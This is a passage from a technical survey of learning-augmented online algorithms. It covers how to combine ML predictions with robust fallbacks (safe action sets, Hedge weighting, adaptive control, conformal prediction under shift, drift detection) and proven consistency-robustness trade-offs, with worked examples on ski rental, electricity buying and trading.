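where the difference is between the next water level and the one the fallback would have reached. The factor q has to cover the added risk in every remaining hour. With 20 hours left, the same difference therefore needs at least 20 times as large a reserve as with one hour left.

If the operator controls the pumps' running time, it is easy to find the safe action closest to the network's proposal. If the operator controls their speed, the set of safe actions may have an irregular shape that makes the search slow. In that case, Yang and colleagues search only along the line between the fallback's action and the network's, and choose the point closest to the network's action that the limit allows. The result is a weighted average of the two actions whose weight changes every hour, so it keeps the guarantee that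 a fixed weight can't provide.

They tested the controller on a year of simulated demand for 20 buildings and then added noise to the demand, as described earlier. This time, the fallback was online gradient descent, which adjusts the pumping in small steps and needs no forecast.

| | Highest risk, ordinary demand | Highest risk, noisy demand | Carbon, ordinary demand (kg) | Carbon, noisy demand (kg) |
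|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 2.04 | 4.09 | 17,994 | 20,494 |
| Safe action set, μ = 0.4 | 2.76 | 4.36 | 17,037 | 19,326 |
| Safe action set, μ = 0.8 | 3.40 | 5.68 | 16,526 | 19,060 |
| Network alone | 6.17 | 11.00 | 16,123 | 18,476 |

With ordinary demand, the controller achieved about 50% of the network's carbon savings at μ = 0.4 and almost 80% at μ = 0.8. With noisy demand, it achieved 58% and 71%. Yang and colleagues define the risk figures as ratios to the fallback's risk. That definition would make the fallback's own figure 1, which it isn't, so they must have used another reference, perhaps the offline optimum.

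The noise doubled the fallback's highest risk, from 2.04 to 4.09, and the combined controller's proven limit doubled with it. At μ = 0.4, the limit is 1.4 times the fallback's highest risk, so it rose from about 2.9 to about 5.7. A guarantee relative to a fallback protects against a bad prediction but not against conditions in which the fallback itself does worse.

The fixed mixture with 20% weight on the network had a lower maximum risk under noise, at 3.32, but it used the earlier fallback with accurate forecasts. With that fallback and μ = 0.4, a safe action set would have kept the risk below about 1.7. The fixed mixture also saved less carbon and, unlike the safe action set, sometimes exceeded the allowed risk in the tests.

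Two other methods show how much the type of safeguard matters. Yang and colleagues trained one controller to keep its average risk no higher than the fallback's. Its highest risk rose from 4.60 with ordinary demand to 7.68 with noisy demand, because the noisy demand differed from the demand on which it had learned to meet that limit. Another controller planned four hours ahead using a neural network's demand forecasts. Noise raised its highest risk from 6.19 to 41.2, far above that of the network that controlled the pumps directly.

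### Reserves in other problems

A reserve can also protect a reward instead of limiting a cost. Yang and colleagues study replenishable budgets in a service that answers requests with AI models of different sizes and runs on stored renewable energy. Larger models give better answers but use more energy. An operator who has used more energy than the fallback would have used may be unable to copy the fallback's later decisions, so the operator may make only decisions that leave enough energy in reserve to secure a set share of the fallback's total reward.

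*Smoothed Online Optimization for Target Tracking* (2025) adds another cost to the problem. An operator incurs costs for its distance from a moving target and for changing position, plus a further cost that an adversary may choose. The paper's algorithm, CoRT, improves on its fallback when predictions are accurate and keeps a competitive guarantee when they are arbitrarily wrong.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) applies a similar idea to an agent that is still learning how its environment works. Before each action, the agent estimates an upper limit on the total cost of taking that action and then handing control to a known cautious policy. If this limit reaches a fixed threshold, the cautious policy takes over for the rest of the run. Since the agent does not know exactly how the environment will respond, it bases the estimate on the worst response consistent with its data.

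This guarantee limits the expected cost, whereas the projection rules limit the cost of every sequence. With a threshold of 10, for example, an agent with a cost of 0.9 in 99% of runs and 900 in the remaining 1% would still meet the guarantee, because its average cost would be about 9.9.

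## Adjusting trust from evidence: past errors, uncertainty estimates and drift detection

A trust parameter or cost allowance fixed in advance stays the same whether the predictor is doing well or badly. An operator can instead adjust it during use, but only on evidence available before the decision. Zhao and colleagues stress that the operator learns the error of the current prediction too late to use it. An adaptive rule therefore needs an observable substitute for that error.

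### Weights that follow past losses

The multiplicative-weights algorithm, also called Hedge, keeps a weight for each of M methods and shrinks the weights of those that do badly. Suppose every loss lies between 0 and 1. All weights start at 1, and after each step the operator multiplies each method's weight by e^(−s × its loss), where s is a learning rate. The operator then picks one method at random to follow at the next step, with probability proportional to its weight.

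Suppose there are two methods and s is ln 4, so a loss of 1 divides a weight by 4 and a loss of 0.5 divides it by 2. The fallback loses 0.5 at every step. The predictor loses nothing for three steps and then 1 at every step.

| Step | Predictor's loss | Probability of following the predictor | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
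| 6 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

Over all ten steps, the expected loss is 5.8, compared with 7 for the predictor and 5 for the fallback.

The difference from the best single method is called regret, and a short proof limits it. The sum of the weights starts at M, and a standard inequality shows that each step multiplies it by at most e^(−s × expected loss + s²/8). At the end, the sum is still at least the best method's weight, e^(−s × best total). Combining these facts gives

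expected total loss ≤ best total + (ln M)/s + sT/8

after T steps. The best choice of s makes the last two terms equal to √(T ln M / 2), which is the regret bound of order √(T log M) that Zhao and colleagues cite. With two methods and 10,000 steps, the regret is at most 59, or about 0.006 a step.

But this compares the operator with the best single method over the whole run, so a good record can delay the response to a failure. If the predictor in the example had worked for 1,000 steps, it would have to fail for another 1,000 before the two weights were equal again. Switching between methods based on accumulated cost has a similar weakness. If the operator never lets either probability fall below 1%, the weights are equal again after only about seven failing steps, but the operator then follows the worse method at least 1% of the time.

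### Low regret with a bad pool

Low regret gives no protection if every method in the pool fails. Suppose ten learned models all lose 1 at every step after a shift, while the offline optimum loses 0.01 per step. The operator's regret is zero, but its loss is 100 times the optimum. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the pool must contain a robust method, or be tied to one, and that the combination must preserve that method's guarantee. Adding more learned models may not help. For example, the three learned weather models that Zhang and colleagues tested tended to err on the same record-breaking events.

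The cost ratio can be high even when the pool contains a perfect method. If the optimum costs 10 over 10,000 steps, a regret of 59 allows a total of 69, almost seven times the optimum. The losses must also reflect the operator's real costs, including any from switching. If they measure only the size of temperature errors, for example, the weights may favour a model that does badly in the rare heatwaves that matter most to a city.

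The same method can choose the trust parameter λ. Khodak, Balcan and colleagues, in *Learning Predictions for Algorithms with Predictions*, apply it to the job-scheduling problem, in which a computer divides its time between following predictions and a fallback. For n jobs and a prediction error η, the cost ratio is at most

min{(1 + 2η/n)/(1 − λ), 2/λ}.

With λ = 0.1, the bound is 1.11 for perfect predictions and never more than 20. With λ = 0.5, it is 2 for perfect predictions and never more than 4. After each batch of jobs, the operator knows the prediction error η and can calculate the bound for every λ, then adjust the weights on the values of λ. Over T batches, the regret grows in proportion to √(T log T). This regret is based on the proven bounds rather than the actual costs, and is measured against the best fixed λ, so it doesn't guarantee a quick response to a shift.

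### Adaptive confidence in control

Model predictive control plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Li (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Control*, lets such a controller adjust its trust in learned forecasts of outside disturbances, such as gusts of wind. The controller plans with

w × learned forecast + (1 − w) × nominal forecast,

where the nominal forecast is a cautious default, such as no disturbance. Li writes λ for the weight w, so a larger λ means more trust in that paper.

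The controller learns each true disturbance one step later. After k steps, the length of a plan, it can calculate how large the mixture's error would have been for any value of w. It adds up the errors over the plan, with less weight on later steps, and squares the sum. The update then uses the slope of this squared error:

new w = w from k steps ago − β × slope, kept between 0 and 1,

where β is the learning rate.

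Large errors reduce trust much faster than correct forecasts restore it. For example, suppose k is 1, β is 0.05, w is 0.5, the nominal forecast is 0 and the true disturbance is 1. If the learned forecast is correct, the squared error is (1 − w)² and its slope is −1, so w rises to 0.55. If the learned forecast is −3, the squared error is (1 + 3w)² and its slope is 15, so w drops to 0. It then takes seven correct forecasts to bring w back above 0.5.

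Li proves that the competitive ratio is at most 1 + 2√ζ + ζ. Up to constant factors, ζ is the sum of three terms divided by the optimal cost. One term comes from planning only k steps ahead, and another comes from having to learn w and grows like the square root of the running time. The third is

E × N / (E + N),

where E and N are the total squared errors of the learned and nominal forecasts. It is zero if the learned forecasts are perfect and never exceeds N, however bad they are. If N is 100, an E of 1 gives 0.99 and an E of 10,000 gives 99. With perfect forecasts, the ratio approaches 1 over a long run if the optimal cost grows in proportion to time and the planning window lengthens slowly.

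A fixed weight can't protect against arbitrarily bad predictions, as Yang and colleagues proved for water pumps. Li's guarantee is consistent with this because it assumes that all forecasts and disturbances come from a set of limited size. Without that assumption, the first bad forecast could do unlimited damage before w changed.

In Li's test, a simulated robot followed a curved path for 200 steps. During the middle third, an attacker added large errors to the forecasts in two of every five steps. The standard controller became unstable, but Li's method cut w to nearly zero and had the lowest total cost. The attack's regular pattern may have helped, because the delay k was also five steps, so each update used a forecast from the same point in the cycle as the current step. An irregular attack would be harder to follow. Li lists as a limitation that the method needs the true disturbances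 to become known exactly.

### Forecasts with a stated probability

If a forecast comes with an estimate of its own reliability, the operator can set trust separately for each decision. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Online Algorithms with Uncertainty-Quantified Predictions*, study forecasts that give a range and a probability δ, where the true value lies outside the range with a probability of at most δ. They measure a rule by its distributionally robust competitive ratio (DRCR), the highest expected cost ratio under any distribution that fits the forecast. This equals

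(1 − δ) × consistency + δ × robustness,

where consistency now means the worst ratio inside the range. The most harmful distribution puts probability 1 − δ on the worst input inside the range and δ on the worst input overall.

For the ski-rental rule of Kumar and colleagues, the DRCR is (1 − δ)(1 + λ) + δ(1 + 1/λ). When δ is at most one half, the DRCR is lowest at λ = √(δ/(1 − δ)), where it equals 1 + 2√(δ(1 − δ)). If the forecast is wrong 10% of the time (δ = 0.1), the best λ is 1/3 and the DRCR is 1.6. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the best λ is about 0.1 and the DRCR is about 1.2.

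Sun and colleagues found a better rule for forecasts of a single number. If the forecast is shorter than the purchase price B, the skier should use the break-even rule, which gives a DRCR of 1 + δ, or 1.1 when δ is 10%. For forecasts longer than about 1.62B, no deterministic rule can achieve a DRCR below 1.6.

*Analyzing the effect of prediction accuracy on the distributionally-robust competitive ratio* (Yoshinaga and Kawase, 2026) shows how the best achievable DRCR depends on δ. For any single rule, the DRCR is a straight line in δ. The best achievable value at each δ is the lowest of these lines, so it never falls as δ grows, and it rises most steeply when δ is small. The first few errors of a very reliable predictor therefore raise the ratio most. Beyond a critical δ, the forecast can't improve on the best random rule that uses no forecasts, whose ratio is about 1.58 when B is large. The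 paper also shows how to calculate this critical δ by linear programming.

They also allow forecasts with several nested ranges, such as a 50% chance of three to five gym visits in a month and an 80% chance of two to ten. The DRCR for this forecast is 0.5 × the worst ratio in the narrow range + 0.3 × the worst ratio in the wide range + 0.2 × the robustness. They caution that it is unclear whether real models can produce reliable nested ranges.

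A range is less useful when two very different outcomes are both likely. If a season will probably last either 30 or 250 days, the range may have to include both. *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (Shen, Vitercik and Wikum, 2025) instead uses the probability v that the season will last longer than B. This probability must be calibrated, which means that when the model gives a probability of 70%, the season lasts longer than B in 70% of cases.

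If a skier rents for k days, with k less than B, and then buys, the cost ratio is at most 1 + k/B in a long season and 1 + B/k in a short one. The expected ratio is therefore at most

1 + v × k/B + (1 − v) × B/k,

which is lowest at k = B√((1 − v)/v). With v = 0.9, the skier buys after B/3 days, and the limit is again 1.6. For any v up to 0.8, waiting until day B gives a better limit, 1 + v. The expected ratio is thus never above 1.8 if the probabilities are calibrated.

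At v = 1, a skier following this rule buys immediately, so a single overconfident forecast can be extremely costly. To prevent this, the skier can assume that each probability may be off by up to α and delay the purchase. This caps the ratio at about 5.6 for α = 0.05 and about 11 for α = 0.01. In a test on New York bike rentals, where users choose between paying by the minute and buying a day pass, the calibrated rule did best on average. Shen and colleagues also used calibrated probabilities to decide which hospital patients to check first for sepsis, which reduced the penalty for delays compared with yes-or-no predictions.

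### When the stated probability is out of date

These results assume that the stated probability still holds. The ski-rental rule with λ = 1/3, the best choice for an error rate of 10%, has a consistency of 4/3 and a robustness of 4. If a shift raises the error rate to 25%, the limit on the rule's expected ratio rises to 2, which the break-even rule guarantees without a forecast. A rule tuned for a more reliable predictor tolerates less deterioration. For the rule tuned for an error rate of 1%, the limit reaches 2 at an error rate of only about 9%.

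Engineers often use conformal prediction to obtain the ranges. Suppose an engineer records a model's errors on 99 past cases that it did not train on, and uses the 90th smallest error as the margin around each new forecast. If the next case comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the range contains the true value at least 90% of the time, a share called coverage. A shift can make large errors more common, and coverage can then fall below 90%.

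A small shift can reduce coverage only slightly. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that coverage falls by at most the total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. When the share of rare inputs rises from 0.1% to 1%, as in the earlier example, coverage can fall only from 90% to 89.1%. The predictor's average loss still quadruples, but coverage doesn't reflect this because it measures only how often forecasts miss, regardless of the resulting loss. For large shifts the bound guarantees little coverage, although *C-GRPO* (2026) reports that actual coverage stayed well above a similar bound when a language model calibrated on school mathematics answered difficult science questions.

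Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, found that a real shift can reduce coverage unevenly across tasks. Lee trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020, set their ranges for 90% coverage with data from February to July, and tested them on later data. The worst failures occurred in models that relied mainly on one feature, such as a transaction number that was new in the test period. In the five tasks where a single feature had more than 40% of the total importance, coverage fell by 77.1, 71.6, 71.2, 18.5 and 0.1 percentage points. In the other three it fell by 8.5 to 11.3 points. Reliance on one feature can be checked before deployment, but it was a much weaker warning sign for neural networks than for the decision-tree models Lee mainly studied.

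Several methods restore coverage under particular assumptions. If only the frequency of inputs has changed, engineers can reweight the old cases as described earlier, but they need to know the weights. A related method handles changes in how often each class occurs, according to the overview in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026). Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use the classifier to assign provisional labels to unlabelled inputs from the new conditions. Their proof assumes that the inputs within each class have moved only a limited distance. The method recovers some of the lost coverage but produces larger sets of possible answers.

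Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about the shift, but needs to know soon whether each forecast was right. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate δ with a changing one:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ × (δ − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the last range missed the true value and 0 otherwise. With a target δ of 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the rate by 0.045 and widens the next range, while a hit raises it by 0.005. After three misses in a row, the rate falls from 0.1 to −0.035, and the next range includes every possible value. A skier who received such a range would have to use the break-even rule.

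The proof consists mostly of summing the updates over T steps, which shows that γ times the difference between the number of misses and δT equals the total change in the rate. That change is limited because the rate always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. In this example, the share of misses over 1,000 steps is therefore within 1.9 percentage points of 10%, whatever the data.

A method could reach 90% coverage by giving an unlimited range nine times out of ten and an empty range the tenth time. The misses might also all come in one heatwave. In Lee's tests, adaptive conformal inference restored overall coverage, but its answers became much less informative. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) improves coverage over shorter periods by combining several values of γ, even when the size of the shift is unknown.

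### An alarm that triggers the fallback

An operator can also use the predictor until a drift detector raises an alarm, instead of adjusting trust continuously. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that an alarm should ignore harmless shifts and that continuous monitoring shouldn't increase the false alarm rate. Repeating an ordinary statistical test does increase that rate. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and is repeated independently every day, the chance of at least one false alarm within 100 days is 99%.

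A sequential test based on betting avoids this problem. Suppose each wrong prediction costs 10 and the fallback costs 1 a step, so the predictor is worth using while it is wrong less than 10% of the time. The test works as follows:

1. The operator starts with an imaginary capital of 1.
2. After each step, the operator multiplies the capital by 2.8 if the prediction was wrong and by 0.8 if it was right.
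3. If the capital reaches 20, the operator switches to the fallback.

At an error rate of 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the capital doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however long the operator keeps testing. If the predictor starts to fail and its next five predictions are wrong, wrong, right, wrong and wrong, the capital goes from 1 to 2.8, 7.8, 6.3, 17.6 and 49, and the fifth one triggers the alarm.

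The capital shrinks while the predictor is accurate, however, and is only 0.11 after ten correct predictions. Such low capital would delay a later alarm, so engineers restart the test regularly. The guarantee then covers the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one.

Exposure, the damage done before the alarm, is the detection delay multiplied by the extra loss per step compared with the fallback. The table gives approximate values for a test whose capital is 1 when the shift begins. In the last column, the operator doesn't learn whether each prediction was right until 30 steps later.

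| Error rate after the shift | Extra loss per step | Delay in steps | Exposure | Exposure with late results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 3 | 27 | 297 |
| 50% | 4 | 7 | 30 | 150 |
| 20% | 1 | 110 | 110 | 140 |

If results arrive immediately, the mildest shift causes the most total loss because it takes so long to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds more generally that the expected detection delay depends inversely on how much the shift raises the average loss. If results arrive late, severe shifts cause the most total loss because they add more at every step of the wait.

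False alarms cost money too. If the predictor is normally wrong 5% of the time, it saves 0.5 a step compared with the fallback, so a false alarm that keeps it out of use for 50 steps costs 25. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) compared five common detectors and found that several raised frequent alarms when nothing had changed. A standard correction for repeated testing greatly reduced these false alarms but made some detectors less sensitive.

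*What Changed?* (2026) tried to adjust common detectors until they gave no false alarms on unchanged data. DDM and EDDM gave false alarms at every setting. Page–Hinkley stopped giving them only at a threshold that made it miss every change in one test set, where ADWIN missed 60% of the changes. A betting test gave no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect changes.

### Shifts that leave the inputs looking normal

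Tests based on errors have to wait for outcomes, while a detector that uses only the inputs can respond almost at once. But it can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes if the distribution of the inputs stays the same, as with the spam-filter user who has the opposite tastes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a simple proof. Any statistic such a detector calculates is a function of the inputs, so if the distribution of the inputs doesn't change, neither does the distribution of the statistic.

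Input detectors also react to harmless changes. In Lee's study, they signalled a shift in all eight tasks, and the strength of the signal had almost no relation to the loss of coverage. An operator who switched to a fallback whenever the detectors signalled a shift would have stopped using both the model whose coverage fell by 0.1 points and the one whose coverage fell by 77.1.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) measured both problems for a model that predicts mental-health outcomes. The share of its positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, but none of the input monitors gave a reliable signal, and some had raised occasional alarms even before the change. A detector that used actual outcomes worked when they were available immediately, but its alarms came several steps late when outcomes took a week to arrive. When they took a month, it raised no alarm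 during the simulated period of about 33 days. According to the study, a delay of a year is the most realistic for mental health.

Seeing outcomes sooner shortens the time an operator relies on a failing predictor, but it can't prevent the first loss. If that loss has no upper bound, the operator also needs a limit on each action, such as clipping or projection.

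## What the protection costs and what it does not cover

Rules that limit the damage from a bad prediction usually also reduce the benefit of a good one. For several problems, researchers have proved that part of this reduction is unavoidable.

### The limit for a skier

In the ski-rental problem, where renting costs 1 a day and buying costs B, Kumar and colleagues' rule has a consistency of 1 + λ and a robustness of 1 + 1/λ. Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, prove that when B is large, no deterministic rule can do better on both measures.

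Suppose a rule has a consistency of 1 + λ, with λ below 1, and the forecast is for a season of more than (1 + λ)B days. If the forecast is right, the optimal cost is B, so the skier may pay at most (1 + λ)B. Renting throughout costs more than that, so the rule must buy on some day t. The total cost is then t − 1 + B, which is within the limit only if t is at most λB + 1.

If the forecast is wrong and the season ends on day t, the skier still buys that day, having seen nothing different up to then. The skier pays t − 1 + B, while renting would have cost t. The ratio is 1 + (B − 1)/t, which is at least 1 + (B − 1)/(λB + 1) and approaches 1 + 1/λ as B grows. With B = 100 and λ = 0.1, for example, the skier has to buy by day 11. If the skier buys on day 11 and the season ends that day, the total is 110 instead of 11. Buying earlier makes the worst ratio higher.

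Many such proofs compare two futures that look the same until it is too late to change the decision. Doing well when the prediction is right (consistency) requires an early commitment, which causes a large loss if the prediction is wrong. The limit doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy, so more training data would not change it. It depends on how much the operator has to commit early and how much of that can be undone.

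Choosing the purchase day at random makes the trade-off milder. Wei and Zhang treat the probability of buying on each day as an unknown, so the limit on expected cost for each season length is a linear constraint. Solving these constraints shows that a robustness of γ requires a consistency of at least γ ln(γ/(γ − 1)). The table compares the best possible values for large B.

| Robustness | Best consistency, fixed purchase day | Best consistency, random purchase day |
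|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.22 |
| 11 | 1.10 | 1.05 |

At high robustness values, randomness roughly halves the extra cost when the forecast is correct. But the figures in the last column are averages over the random choice, and a skier who skis only one season may pay more than the average.

### Cheap and expensive protection

Protection requires a much smaller sacrifice in some problems. When a computer has two jobs of unknown length, Wei and Zhang found a rule that is optimal if the predictions are perfect and stays within twice the optimum otherwise. Without predictions, the best possible guarantee for two jobs is 4/3 of the optimum. For n jobs, any rule with a consistency of 1 has a robustness of at least n. With 100 jobs, relaxing the consistency from 1 to 1.01 reduces this lower bound from 100 to 3.8, but nobody has shown that a rule can reach 3.8. At a consistency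 of 1.11, the time-sharing rule of Kumar and colleagues guarantees a robustness of about 11, while the proven lower bound is about 2.1.

In online bidding, a player makes increasing bids until one reaches an unknown threshold, and pays for all of them. A computer that restarts a job with longer and longer time limits has the same problem. Without a prediction, the best random strategy has an expected cost of e ≈ 2.718 times the threshold. In *The Pareto Frontier of Randomized Learning-Augmented Online Bidding*, Degryse, Zaakour and colleagues (2026) found the best possible trade-off between robustness (the cost ratio guaranteed however wrong the prediction is) and consistency (the ratio guaranteed when it is right) for every robustness of 2.885 or more. At 2.885, the consistency is 1.44, so a player who accepts a guarantee about 6% weaker can nearly halve the expected cost when the prediction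 is right.

At the other extreme, a consistency of 1 + ε in metrical task systems can force a robustness that grows exponentially in 1/ε. Christianson and colleagues proved that even randomized rules cannot avoid this. Their hard case places points on a line. The number of points grows only in proportion to 1/ε, but the distance between the outermost points grows exponentially, so the trade-off is milder when all distances are modest. It is also milder when k vehicles have to travel to requests as they arrive, because DART's robustness then grows only in proportion to k/ε.

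Rutten and colleagues study cost functions that rise by at least α for each unit of distance from their minimum. When α is 0.2, no deterministic rule with a consistency below 1.5 has finite robustness.

### When moving gradually is cheaper

Perfect consistency also rules out finite robustness when the switching cost is half the squared distance, as Rutten and colleagues show. Under such a cost, a move of 1 unit costs 0.5 in one step but only 0.05 in ten equal steps, so an operator who knows about the move in advance can save a lot by starting early.

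Suppose a machine starts at position 0, and being at position x costs 0.005x² per step. After many steps it must be at either 0 or 1, and the prediction is 1. If the prediction is wrong, the optimum is to stay at 0 at no cost, so any earlier movement makes the cost ratio infinite. A rule with finite robustness must therefore stay at 0 until the last step. If the prediction is right, the rule then incurs a cost of 0.5 by moving to 1 in one step. Ten equal steps would have cost about 0.064, including the cost of the positions on the way, and the best plan costs about 0.048. The rule's consistency is thus at least 10.5. An existing rule that ignores predictions already achieves that ratio, so predictions cannot improve the guarantee in this case.

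The argument depends on a future in which staying still costs nothing. In the exception that Li and colleagues found, that future cannot occur, because the fallback incurs a minimum switching cost in every step. The operator's spending limit therefore rises from the first step, which allows the operator to start moving early.

### Buying electricity with a peak charge

*Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (Bibbens, Lechowicz and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two-futures argument to buying electricity. A buyer needs one unit of energy by a deadline. The buyer pays the market price for each purchase, plus a charge of C times the largest amount bought in any single period. Prices lie between known limits L and U.

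Suppose there are 100 periods, prices can range from 0 to 100, and C is 5. The price is 39.9 for the first 50 periods, and the advice is to buy one unit evenly over them. This costs 39.9 plus a peak charge of 5/50 = 0.1, or 40 in total. If the price then rises to 100, the advice was optimal. A rule with a consistency of 1.25 may cost at most 50 in this case, which is the price of half a unit at 100, so it must buy at least half the unit in the first 50 periods.

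If the price instead falls to 0, a buyer following the rule has already spent at least 20. Waiting and spreading the purchase over the last 50 periods would have cost only the peak charge of 0.1, so the ratio is at least 200. Bibbens and colleagues also give a rule that uses no advice and whose ratio never exceeds about 89 in this setting. A buyer who insists on a consistency of 1.25 must therefore accept a much weaker guarantee than one who ignores the advice.

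In general, the robustness is at least κ/(12(1 + ε)), where κ = U/(L + C/T), T is the number of periods and 1 + ε is the consistency. Bibbens and colleagues give a rule that matches this lower bound up to a constant factor. The rule follows the advice only while the cost of doing so stays within a budget. A fixed mixture of the advice and the fallback does worse because it includes a fixed share of any peak that bad advice creates.

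### Small errors with large effects

The consistency guarantee applies only when a prediction is exactly right, and real predictions rarely are. A rule is brittle if an arbitrarily small prediction error can weaken its guarantee from the consistency bound to the robustness bound.

In one-way trading, a seller sells a holding in parts as the price changes and must sell whatever remains at the end at the lowest possible price. Suppose prices range from 1 to 100, and a seller with one unit wants to guarantee at least a tenth of the highest price that occurs. *Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Conversion Problems* (2021) shows that no deterministic rule with this robustness of 10 can have a consistency below about 1.17, where consistency is the worst-case ratio of the highest price to the seller's revenue when the prediction is correct.

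To reach 1.17 when the forecast is a peak of 100, the seller has to save as much as possible to sell at that price. As the price climbs, the seller sells only enough at each new high to secure a tenth of it, which uses about 24% of the holding by the time the price nears 100. If the price reaches 100, the seller sells the remaining 76% and earns about 85 in total. If it peaks at 99.99 and then collapses, the seller earns about 10. Selling more at 99.99 would have prevented this, but it would also have reduced the earnings at 100 and worsened the consistency. Benomar and Perchet (2025) report in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* that every rule with the best possible trade-off for one-way trading is brittle, a result they credit to earlier work.

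Benomar and Perchet found the same weakness in a rule for searching along a line. The searcher doesn't know whether the target is to the left or the right, so they go out in alternating directions, doubling the distance each time. With a prediction, the searcher scales these trips so that one of them ends at the predicted position. If the target is 100 metres to the right, as predicted, the searcher walks about 300 metres in total. If it is at 101 metres, the searcher turns back one metre too early, goes 200 metres to the left of the start, and walks about 900 metres in total before reaching the target.

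The remedy is to aim slightly too far. The searcher multiplies the predicted distance by 1 + ρξ, where ξ is a random positive number with a mean of 1 and ρ sets the size of the margin. With ρ = 0.5, the consistency worsens from 3 to 4 and the robustness stays at 9, but the expected ratio for the target at 101 metres falls from nearly 9 to at most about 4.2.

Smoothness does not always require worse consistency or robustness. In one-max search, the trader can accept only one price, and gets the lowest possible price if they accept none. Suppose prices again range from 1 to 100 and the trader wants a consistency of 2 and a robustness of 50, a pair on the best possible trade-off. An earlier rule accepts the first price of at least 50 whenever the forecast peak is 50 or more. If the forecast is 50 and the price peaks at 49.99, the trader gets 1.

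Benomar, Croissant and colleagues (2025) show in *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* that for a forecast of 50, any threshold from 25 to 50 gives the same consistency and robustness. Their threshold rises steadily with the forecast and is about 25.5 in this case, so the trader gets at least that much if the price peaks at 49.99. If the forecast is off by 10%, the rule still guarantees about 31% of the highest price. No deterministic rule with the same consistency and robustness can offer a better guarantee of this form. In one-way trading, there is no such choice when the forecast is 100, because selling any more below 100 worsens the consistency.

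Smoothness can have other drawbacks. In ski rental, Benomar and Perchet kept consistency and robustness fixed and varied only how the ratio rises with the error. The smoothest version performed worse on average when the forecast had a known probability of at least one half of leading to the right choice between renting and buying.

### Tuning the rule to the forecast

A rule can have the best possible consistency and robustness and still perform worse than it needs to on many forecasts, because both measure its performance only on the worst forecast. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) calculates the two separately for each forecast. The method first finds the best consistency that a chosen robustness target allows, then looks for the decision with the best robustness that doesn't worsen that consistency.

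Suppose B is 100, λ is 0.1 and the forecast is a season of 20 days. The rule of Kumar and colleagues would buy on day 1,000, with a cost ratio of up to 11. Planning to buy on day 100 instead would cost the same if the forecast is right, since the season ends before then, and the ratio would never exceed 2. The rule still has the best overall trade-off, because the limit of 11 is unavoidable after a long forecast.

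The method can also allow for small errors by treating any outcome within a distance ε of the forecast as if the forecast were correct. This avoids the sudden loss when a forecast is slightly wrong, but it may worsen the consistency for exact forecasts. In tests on computer power management and on trading a stock-market volatility index, the tuned rules did better than earlier ones for most forecasts.

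### What the guarantee leaves out

Even the best trade-off protects only against what its proof covers. A guarantee relative to a fallback gives little protection if the fallback also fails, and the water pumps' fallback had already weakened when demand became noisy. If the fallback has no proven limit on its loss, as with a physics-based weather forecast, the combination of predictor and fallback has no proven limit either.

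A shift can also break the fallback's assumptions. A trader who has no forecast but knows that prices range from 1 to 100 can accept the first price of 10 or more and be sure to get at least a tenth of the highest price. If the market changes and the price climbs gradually to 1,000, the same trader still sells at 10 and gets only a hundredth of the highest price. Bibbens and colleagues assume that the buyer knows the price limits and the number of periods. If the number of periods is unknown and prices can fall to 0, the worst ratio of any rule grows in proportion to that number, because a buyer who purchases early may miss a long run of free electricity, and one who waits may have to buy everything at the highest price. For their projection method, Li and colleagues assume that costs are convex and change smoothly, and acknowledge that real costs may not meet these conditions.

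A limit on total cost also allows a single step to be very bad. Suppose the fallback costs 1 per step for 1,000 steps and the cost allowance μ is 0.5. The combined rule may then cost up to 1,500 in total. If it costs 1 in each of the first 999 steps, the last step may cost 501 without breaking the guarantee. A company might accept that in a yearly electricity bill, but a hospital that could lose power for a night needs a separate limit on each step.

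The guarantee covers only the costs that the designer included. Suppose electricity costs 39 in one period and 40 in the other 99. A buyer who considers only the market price buys the whole unit at 39, which is optimal. If the contract also includes a peak charge of C = 50, this buyer pays 89 in total, more than half of it for the peak charge, while spreading the purchase evenly would have cost about 40.5. The rule still meets its proven guarantee, because the designer did not include the peak charge in it.

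Finally, a guaranteed limit can be far too large to help. Adaptive Online Switching, the rule of Rutten and colleagues, has a consistency of 1.6 when δ is 0.5 and γ is 0.1. If α is also 0.5, their proof shows only that its cost is at most about 3,900 times the fallback's. The fallback alone never costs more than four times the optimum in that setting. The rule may do far better in practice, but then the evidence for its safety comes from tests, and rare events are hard to test.

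### Paying for protection or improving the predictor

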